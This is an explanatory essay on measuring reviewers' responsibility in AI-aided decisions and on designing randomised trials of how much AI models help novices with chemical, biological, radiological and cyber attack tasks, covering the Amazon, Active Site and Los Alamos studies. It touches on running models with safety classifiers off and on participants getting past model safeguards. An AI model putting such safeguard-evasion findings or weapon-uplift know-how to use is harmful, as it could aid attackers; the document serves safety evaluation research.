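The score measures how independent the reviewer's decisions are of the AI's advice, but it does not measure whether they are good. A reviewer who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would reverse about half of its recommendations and score close to 1, but one who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because the decisions would be perfectly predictable from the AI's advice.

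The score is also an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier measure for single events, which gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that person's choice to decide the outcome. A reviewer with the final say on a report scores 1, because their choice already decides it. If three reviewers vote and all approve, one of the others would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each scores ½. By this measure, the reviewer who scored 0.14 would score 1 for each of the 100 decisions, since they could have stopped any of them.

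### Whether a low score is an excuse

The reviewer could have scored 0.14 after reading every file carefully or after barely opening them. If the AI made exactly two errors and the reviewer reversed both, nobody could have done better. If the AI made 20, the reviewer missed at least 18.

A low score excuses the reviewer only if they couldn't reasonably have done more. Suppose the firm expects 100 decisions in a seven-hour day, which allows about four minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the reviewer can check 21 cases and has to approve or reject the other 79 almost without checking them. The firm is then mainly to blame for errors in those 79, although the reviewer should still have reported the problem if they could. If the firm allowed 20 minutes for each case and the reviewer spent two, the low score doesn't excuse them.

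For the organisation, a low score is a warning in either case. Douer and Meyer conclude that human responsibility is often low even in systems that give people major functions, and that general promises to keep "humans in the loop" are misleading. A company whose reviewers almost never change anything shouldn't present their approval as a strong safeguard unless it has other evidence that they would catch an error. If the AI is so accurate that there is little to correct, most of the safety comes from the AI.

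*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which the model's responsibility score was strongly related to both participants' measured influence and how responsible they felt. A reviewer with little influence may therefore feel less responsible and could plausibly start to check less carefully.

Douer and Meyer warn that their model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how the person and the machine behave. A company that replaces its AI model every few months would have to re-estimate the score each time. I would use the score to compare ways of organising a review, but never to divide blame for a particular accident.

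### Records that make responsibility traceable

The drafts and chat logs recommended earlier help to show where a claim came from. To trace responsibility for errors, an organisation also needs a record of the conditions in which people made decisions. For important work, it should keep:

- the AI's recommendation, the model version and the information the reviewer could see
- the reviewer's decision, the time available and the reason for any reversal
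- the name of the person who adopted each major judgment, with a note of what they checked
- the names of those who chose the system, set the workload and had the power to stop the process
- reports of errors, what the organisation corrected and whom it told

The fourth item matters most for avoiding scapegoats. Without it, investigators will find the reviewer's name on every mistake and no record of the manager who allowed four minutes per case. The organisation should keep these records for as long as a client could bring a claim, and limit access to people who handle complaints or check the system.

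An inexpensive way to check whether reviewers are thinking for themselves is to have them record a decision before seeing the AI's in a random tenth of cases. If these first decisions match the AI's 98% of the time, a reviewer who rarely reverses the AI's decisions may simply agree with them. If they match only 80% of the time but the final decisions match 98%, the reviewer is giving way in most disagreements. The organisation can then use the outcomes of those cases to judge whether the reviewer was right to give way.

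## Designing a study of AI help with dangerous tasks

Most methods for studying joint work try to isolate what the person contributed, but AI developers sometimes need to isolate the AI's contribution. Before releasing a model, they want to know how much it would add to someone's ability to build a weapon or attack a computer network, beyond what that person could do with public tools. Researchers therefore have to subtract what the person contributes, usually by running a randomised trial, in which they randomly choose who gets the AI.

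### Uplift as a threshold

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which define levels of risk and the company's response when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the second of three tiers for chemical and biological risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. A second threshold, for novel weapons, covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would have to recruit if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

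Crossing a threshold can delay a product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model with "High" capability before deploying it. For "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

The frameworks don't specify how much help counts as "meaningful" or "significant", and the measured amount depends on the baseline. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a test task with the tools of 2021, and three successive models raise this to 15%, 25% and 35%. If a company compares each model with the one before it, uplift is always 10 percentage points and never reaches a limit of 15. Compared with the 2021 tools, the third model adds 30 points. A researcher quoted in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem.

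A fixed baseline avoids the problem but is hard to recreate, because researchers can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2021. Comparing a model with current tools is still useful, since it estimates what releasing the model would add. A company should report both figures and label the older baseline as an estimate.

### Choosing participants and tasks

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. They also have to decide how much a "novice" may know. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's study of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants in its biology group needed at least one relevant college-level course but couldn't have completed a major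 or minor in a related field. Someone with a biology degree would fit Anthropic's description of a basic technical background but be too qualified for this group.

Gupta and colleagues exclude experts because they could already plan an attack, which makes sense when the question is what a model newly enables. They also exclude people with no training because such people couldn't act on the model's advice. This second exclusion is less convincing, since an AI that can explain every term might help complete beginners most, and a study without them can't detect this.

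The tasks also have to be safe substitutes for the real ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Researchers can't check whether substitutes predict uplift on the most dangerous tasks, because they would have to measure people doing what they want to prevent. A substitute also covers only some of the routes an attacker might take. One of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

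### The control group and the AI-alone condition

Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow the control group only internet search or other tools without AI, while others provide human experts or different software. The uplift figure depends on this choice, so a report should state exactly what the control group could use.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. If only the AI group gets a two-hour lesson, the trial measures the combined effect of the AI and the lesson. Giving the control group an equally long lesson on searching the literature would make the comparison fairer.

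Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to run the AI alone on the same tasks, which helps show whether novices improved its answers or just copied them.

They propose reporting uplift as a ratio:

U = success with the AI / success without it

A ratio is easy to understand but can hide the size of the danger. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives a U of only 3 but adds ten times as many successes. If nobody in the control group succeeds but someone with the AI does, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has given people a new capability. In a small study, this may be chance. If 26% of people could do the task unaided, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that nobody in a control group of ten would succeed. Researchers should therefore report both success rates and their margins of error.

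### Contamination of the control group

It is harder to keep the treatment from the control group in an AI trial than in a drug trial, where they usually can't get the drug. Participants may have a chatbot on their phones, and some will use it despite instructions, as people did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the AI and 30% with it, a true uplift of 20 points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the AI, that group's success rate rises to 15%. If a fifth of the AI group ignores the AI, that group's rate falls to 26%. The measured uplift is then 11 points, just over half the true uplift.

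The guidelines recommend reporting this 11-point difference between the groups as assigned, then estimating the effect on people whose AI use depended on their group. In the example, 80% of one group and 25% of the other used the AI, a gap of 55 percentage points, so the estimate is 11 / 0.55, or 20 points. This works only if researchers know who used the AI and the AI helps people who break the rules about as much as everyone else. Removing the people who broke the rules would be worse, because they may be the most determined participants, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

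Preventing participants from breaking the rules is better than correcting for it afterwards. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit breaking the rules without penalty. They also recommended keeping the groups apart so that people with the AI don't pass on what they learn to people without it. Paying participants for success makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control group more reason to cheat.

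### Changing models and changing users

The AI can change during a trial. One practitioner described a model that began refusing many more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If half the participants use the model before such an update and half use it after, the average result may describe neither version. This problem is less likely to affect brief laboratory tasks than studies that last for months.

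Researchers need the developer to keep one version of the AI system available throughout the study, including its safety filters, hidden instructions and connected tools. They also have to decide whether to leave the filters on. A trial with the filters on estimates what an ordinary user could do, while a trial with them off is closer to what an attacker who got around them could do.

Users' skill with AI also changes over time. A practitioner from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift at first and much more after six months of learning to use AI. A trial with untrained participants measures what people can do with the model today, but a company deciding whether to release it also needs to know what they could do after a few years of practice. Training the participants helps estimate this, though a few hours of lessons are a poor substitute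 for years of use.

The guidelines recommend measuring people's experience with AI before assigning them to groups, so that each group has a similar mix of experience. Otherwise the AI group could do better partly because it happened to have more experienced users.

### Blind scoring and the cost of each error

Participants know whether they have an AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try, but the scorers don't need to know who had one. Under the guidelines, researchers should remove identifying information, shuffle the work and check that scorers agree with one another. In Amazon's study, staff also removed phrases such as "the LLM told me". Scorers may still recognise an AI's style, so researchers should ask them to guess which participants had an AI and check how often they are right.

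Researchers disagree more about how strong the evidence has to be. The guidelines set a significance level, α, of 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, so if the AI had no effect, a study would have a 0.5% chance of wrongly reporting one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the usual 0.05, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also want studies large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time.

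With 100 people in each group and true success rates of 10% and 30%, the choice looks like this:

| Significance level | False alarms if there is no effect | Real effects missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | about 5% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | about 20% |

The stricter level is sensible for a claim that a chatbot makes office workers more productive, but for a decision about mass casualties, missing one real effect in five seems worse than having more false alarms. Keeping both error rates low in this example would take about 150 people per group.

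The guidelines treat statistical evidence as a matter of degree, so they are less rigid than the number makes them seem. Both works also warn against reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect. If a trial finds an uplift of 8 points with a confidence interval from −4 to 20, it hasn't ruled out an uplift of 15. To claim that a model's uplift is below 15 points, researchers need the whole interval to lie below 15.

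*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects yes/no tests on the grounds that regulators and designers don't currently face a single "go/no-go" decision. It recommends describing in detail how the AI changes people's behaviour instead. But a company that has promised to withhold a model above a threshold does face a go/no-go decision. Detailed descriptions are still valuable because they can show that participants failed for a reason the next model could remove.

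### Amazon's three-group study

Amazon's study had 527 non-expert participants, whom the researchers chose from more than 2,000 people who registered. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a set target and budget, and nobody carried out any part of the plans. There were three groups in each of the four weapon domains:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Planned with internet search only | Revised the plan with the AI |
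| B | Planned with internet search only | Did not return |
| C | Planned with the AI | Did not return |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the AI's effect on writing a plan from scratch, which the researchers measured by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. "Revisionist" uplift is the AI's effect on improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing Group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

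A pool of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which had AI help. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan, and an extra expert scored it when their scores differed widely. They rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and the chance of success.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" if at least one rating improved in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many ratings, and equal to at least a tenth of the scale's range. They set these criteria in advance so they could not choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

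| Domain | AI-assisted work rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why a control group is necessary. Experts rated the AI-assisted work almost equally highly in the two domains, but only one domain showed a material improvement over what people could do with a search engine. A company that looked only at the quality of the AI's instructions would have reached the same conclusion about both.

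In the revision test, Group A had four more hours to work on the second day, and no group revised its plans without the AI, so some of the improvement could come from the extra time. Bringing back half of Group B to revise with internet search alone would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the extra time. The extra time alone can't produce a finding of material uplift, because the same rating must also improve in the comparison with Group C.

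But requiring improvement on both comparisons makes real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the results are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The rule would also not count uplift as material if a model helped people write plans from scratch but didn't help them revise. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. For a safety decision, a strong result on either comparison should be enough to trigger further testing.

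Another criterion was the plans' reliability, with thresholds based on how often known past plots had led to an attack. Chemical plans needed a 55% chance of delivering a weapon, while radiological plans needed only 7%. Experts' ratings averaged 11% and 23% respectively, so the radiological plans passed but would have failed by the chemical standard. These ratings are also guesses about untested plans, which makes them hard to compare with historical frequencies.

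Amazon found the radiological uplift in tests before release, then trained the model to reduce it and updated the content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests, but give no figures for those tests. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon or a consultancy, Nemesys Insights, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

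### METR's lessons from a laboratory trial

Written plans leave out the practical skill that laboratory work requires. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices did basic laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of lessons from the trial.

The trial measured the combined effect of the models and the participants' skill in using them. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the AI find the fault. A disappointing result could therefore mean that the models lacked the knowledge or that people didn't know how to obtain it from them. The second problem could disappear without any new model, as users learn or other companies build better tools.

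Trials like this are also too slow for commercial releases. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch, and four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although according to METR's account, the need for skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Most costs are fixed, so adding another model to the same trial is fairly cheap.

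The account proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests for the releases in between. This works if the company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model, so for downloadable models the trial would have to come before release.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. This is attractive because benchmarks are quick to run, but it needs data from many earlier trials, and there are few good ones. Of the nine public evaluations in their review, four didn't give the number of participants and only one released its data. Benchmarks also can't measure further improvement once the best AI models score near the maximum.

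Studies of experts will be harder still. Experts are difficult to recruit, and when the task is to invent something new, there is no established procedure to score them against. Such research could also produce dangerous knowledge, so it needs stricter oversight. As a result, the thresholds for novel weapons have the weakest evidence, even though they concern some of the worst outcomes. METR's account recommends starting pilot studies now and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

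### When an agent does most of the task

All these trials assume that the person does a substantial part of the work. An AI agent that can complete a task from a short instruction makes this assumption doubtful. In an invented computer task, the success rates might change like this:

| AI system | Novice alone | AI alone | Novice with AI | Uplift | Added by the novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early chatbot | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5 points | 10 points |
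| Better chatbot | 5% | 20% | 30% | 25 points | 10 points |
| Autonomous agent | 5% | 60% | 58% | 53 points | −2 points |

Uplift is highest in the last row, where the novice contributes only the goal. That uplift is almost entirely the agent's own success rate minus the 5% the novice could achieve alone. A company could learn nearly as much by running the agent by itself, which takes days rather than months. A trial with novices might even understate the danger, because some of them would interfere with a working plan.

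Some risk thresholds can already be reached without uplift to a person. The top tiers for biological and cyber risk in OpenAI's framework can apply to a model that completes the work "without human intervention". In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High threshold.

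Uplift per task also does not capture the effect of scale. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a network and one person runs it against 100 networks, the chance of at least one success is 87%, provided the attempts are independent. A trial that gave each participant one network would show an uplift of at most two percentage points. For cyber attacks, researchers also need to measure how many attempts one person can run and what each costs.

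Laboratory work is different because an AI agent without access to equipment needs a person to do the physical work. The AI may choose the method, explain each step and diagnose every failure, while the person measures, mixes and keeps samples clean. An AI-alone score of zero would reflect a lack of equipment rather than a lack of knowledge. Trials with people therefore remain necessary, and they mainly test whether a novice can carry out the AI's instructions.

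## What studies of AI help with biological tasks found

Two large studies compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and their results seem at first to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology problems on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the eight-week laboratory trial from which METR drew its lessons, and found that novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks.

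| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Active Site, a research nonprofit |
| Participants | 57 novices, in cohorts of 10 and 47 | 153 novices |
| Work | Eight sets of questions and programming tasks, the longest taking up to 13 hours | Five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions |
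| AI systems | Several models from 2025, with their usual safeguards | Models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with safety classifiers off |
| Main result | About 17% of answers right with AI, 5% without | 5.2% finished the core sequence with AI, 6.6% without |

Both studies mostly used models from the first half of 2025, so neither is a good guide to what current models can do for a novice.

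### Novices with AI at a computer

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from roughly 5% to just over 17%. The effect is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but even with AI, novices got more than four in five of these difficult questions wrong.

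On four of the tests, the researchers also compared novices with experts who had no AI. The novices with AI outscored the experts on three. On one of these, a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the novices with AI scored 27.7%, the experts 22.2% and the novices without AI 5.1%. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI 25.3%.

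This comparison favours the novices because they had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Experts given the same time might have done better. The result does show that novices with a chatbot and more time can match specialists on some written problems.

The best model working alone often beat the novices using AI. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the aided novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, it scored 60.5% and they scored 42.2%. By the definitions used earlier, augmentation was large but synergy was negative. Participants with AI often tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed.

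However, the researchers identified the best model after seeing all the scores, which a novice using several chatbots could not do. The average model is a fairer comparison, and on a test about human pathogens it scored 41.1%, almost the same as the aided novices' 41.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the aided novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation with the models helped. A few participants also found questions from this test online, which may explain part of the lead.

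### Weaknesses of the computer study

Of the 57 participants, ten had non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English and film. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long programming task, either with AI or without it.

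The results on biological knowledge depend on ten people. This part of the study had 206 questions, but usually only two people answered each one. The same people worked with and without the AI, so neither condition had a more able group. But they could have applied what they learned from the AI to the questions they answered without it, which would make the uplift look smaller.

Differences in motivation could have made AI look more helpful than it was. Participants knew which condition they were in, and most of those answering the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. Someone without AI had little reason to keep trying a virology question they couldn't understand, and the rules let them stop when they were making no progress. Some participants had also tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

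Other problems are probably less serious. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results. On the longest virology task, the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the final section. This was the only test where AI gave no advantage. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, perhaps because everyone received the research paper containing the key method.

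Zhang and colleagues' strongest claim about safeguards, that they hardly reduce dangerous use, goes beyond the study's evidence. In their notes, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But people may not mention every refusal, and some questions covered ordinary laboratory techniques that a model has no reason to refuse. Testing the safeguards would require counting the dangerous requests and how many of them the models answered.

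### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial tested people's ability to do laboratory work as well as find information. Hong and colleagues recruited people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave all of them a four-hour lesson in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with a list of goals but no instructions on how to reach them. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the standard.

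The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. In an exit survey, only four of the 76 reported occasionally using AI to help with the study, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. The control group was much less affected by AI use than those in most studies of AI.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that represent part of the work of making a virus. Four people with AI did so and five people without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

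| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

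People with AI also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people did the steps in order, and a few more good starts in the AI group could put it ahead on most of the later steps too.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability of at least some benefit. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But it uses far more data than a comparison based only on the nine people who completed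 the core sequence.

Participants' own opinions were less favourable to the AI. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches a novice more than reading a description of it.

### What a trial of this size could detect

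Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only 6.6% of the control group finished, which made the trial much less informative.

A short calculation shows how large the effect would have needed to be. The researchers used a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for a benefit from AI. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 1.645 + 0.842, or 2.49, standard errors. If 20% of the AI group finished, the standard error would be:

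√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 77) ≈ 0.054

AI would have had to roughly triple the completion rate, from 6.6% to 20%, for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect. That is a difference of 13.4 percentage points (0.054 × 2.49). With a two-sided test, which also looks for harm, the AI group would have needed a rate of about 22%.

The trial would often have missed smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a completion rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would mean a rate between 17% and 18%. A new trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

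These figures describe what the trial could have found, and its results rule out some of those possibilities. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of finishing. A standard interval for the difference between the rates runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. An uplift of 15 points on the core sequence is therefore very unlikely for these novices and models, but an uplift of 5 points is quite possible.

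Whether 5 percentage points is a small effect depends on the baseline. Here, an increase of that size would nearly double the number of novices who could finish, so a company could reasonably treat it as meaningful help.

The trial also has limits that more participants wouldn't fix. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, so finishing all three would not show that someone could carry out a complete project alone. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and someone with more time might make better use of the same advice.

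### Where participants with AI went wrong

A completion rate doesn't show why people failed. One popular explanation was that they lacked tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that were the main obstacle, a better chatbot would make little difference.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation using the trial's chat transcripts, laboratory notebooks and other records. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), concentrated on the DNA task, where people had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before starting laboratory work. Choosing the materials required no manual skill, and the researchers expected an AI to be good at this kind of problem.

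According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials chose the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

However, many of the 56 had asked for several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out which materials each person had used in their last attempt, and got a very different picture:

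| Stage | People remaining | People lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. In the original analysis, 44 of these failures seemed to come after the right choice of materials. In the new analysis, 31 people had chosen the wrong materials or method, and only 17 had a workable plan and still failed. About two thirds of the failures therefore had a cause other than poor manual skill.

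The transcripts connect many of these wrong choices to the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often got this task wrong. Some of the 31 people may instead have chosen wrongly because they gave the AI too little information or ignored a correct answer. The counts cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether people with only the internet chose better.

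Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate for the hands-on part could be "as high as" this. It is an upper estimate because the 29 were not a random sample. People who noticed that the AI's suggestion was wrong, or knew what to ask, were probably also more careful at the bench, so the other 31 would probably have succeeded less often even with the right plan. If none of those 31 could have done the practical work, the rate for all 60 would be 20% (12 of 60), the lowest possible estimate.

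Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. Older models performed much worse when prompts were badly written, a serious weakness in a tool for novices, who often don't know which details an expert would mention.

By a rough calculation, better advice might have roughly doubled the number of people who completed the DNA task. If a newer model had led all 60 people to the right plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group without AI. This scenario is generous because it applies the upper estimate to everyone. The effect on the core sequence would be smaller, since participants would still have had to complete the two other tasks.

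The reanalysis shows that process logs are valuable but easy to misread. The list of requested materials accurately recorded what people asked for, but not what they used, so correcting the mistake required the notebooks.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for this kind of detailed observation. It describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

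Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four with AI and three without. However, the paper describes only one additional success in the group without AI, which would bring its total to two. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the totals partly reflect that help.

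The researchers draw no strong conclusions from these numbers. They prefer detailed description to significance tests, partly because participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to define. They recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone can attempt, even after failing an earlier one, and taking several measurements in each to show where the AI helped or hindered.

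An early version of the study used a ChatGPT model that could process video and speech. The model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later model avoided this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. Neither problem would show up in a success rate, and a developer could fix both.

The Active Site trial partly supports this argument. Its most useful explanation of the null result came from notebooks and transcripts rather than the significance test. But without a randomly assigned control group, detailed notes could easily mislead. An observer who watched only the AI group would have seen people make progress with the AI's help, and might have credited the AI with progress that the control group also made using search engines and videos.

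The Los Alamos task was too easy to leave much room for uplift, since most of the control group eventually completed it, while the core sequence at Active Site was so hard that almost everyone failed with or without AI. Researchers would learn more from a future trial if they used a larger pilot to find tasks that perhaps a quarter of the control group can complete.

### What forecasters expected

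Few people had predicted the Active Site result. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters to forecast how many participants would complete the core sequence (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| | Without AI | With AI |
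|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their medians imply that AI would multiply the completion rate by about 1.3, close to the pooled model's later estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. With only 17 virologists, the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the experts mainly misjudged the novices rather than the AI. METR similarly counts the new evidence on what novices can do without AI among the trial's most valuable results, because experts had disagreed about it.

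Parry and colleagues also asked how the result changed people's estimates of the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A small change was reasonable, given how many effects the trial could have missed.

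After seeing the result, the median forecaster expected only 7% of the AI group to finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts came before the reanalysis, which gives a reason to expect a larger improvement. The forecasters may have attributed the low completion rate to novices' limited manual skill, but much of the failure in the DNA task came from choosing the wrong plan.

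When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine that a repeat of the trial found 25% of participants finishing with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. This fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker would face many obstacles that the trial left out.

### Models from autumn 2026

The newest evidence comes from tests of models working alone. These tests give some evidence of whether the models' advice is good enough to follow, but they can't show how much the models would help a novice.

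*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, tested five AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genetics research. Each agent received the records that the scientists had at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The researchers compared its choice with the laboratory's decision. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the marking criteria.

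The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. This matters for studies of uplift because the person using the AI would have to supply the hint. An experienced biologist might give one without thinking, but a novice wouldn't know what was missing. If the same is true of other laboratory work, current models could help experts more than novices, and trials that recruit only novices would miss the larger effect.

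Part of the low score may come from the marking, since a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only good one. The result also concerns open-ended research, which is harder than following an established procedure.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another test, made up of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. This is closer to what the Active Site participants needed when they had to work out why an experiment had failed. But the test supplies the data, whereas a novice has to notice that something looks wrong, record it and show it to the AI.
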